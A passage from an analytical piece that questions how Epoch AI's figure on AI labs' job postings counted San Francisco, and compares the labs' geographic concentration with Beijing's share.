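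The figure therefore probably covers only some of the postings or an area wider than San Francisco. Wu and colleagues may have counted only technical staff, as they did for experience, or only jobs in the US. They may have counted every posting that listed San Francisco among several cities, or meant the whole Bay Area, which they mention in the same passage and which includes Silicon Valley. They name the four labs in a note on the figure but don't explain how they counted.

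If Epoch AI meant the Bay Area, the comparison with Beijing is fairer than it looks. Beijing is a municipality of about 16,000 square kilometres, nearly as large as the nine counties of the Bay Area and more than a hundred times the size of the city of San Francisco. If the American figure counts only jobs in the US, the Chinese figure should exclude jobs abroad too. Even if all of the 7% outside the three hubs were abroad, excluding them would raise Beijing's share only to about 68%. American labs would still be more concentrated in one place, as long as their 85%, like Beijing's share, counts every posting that lists the city.
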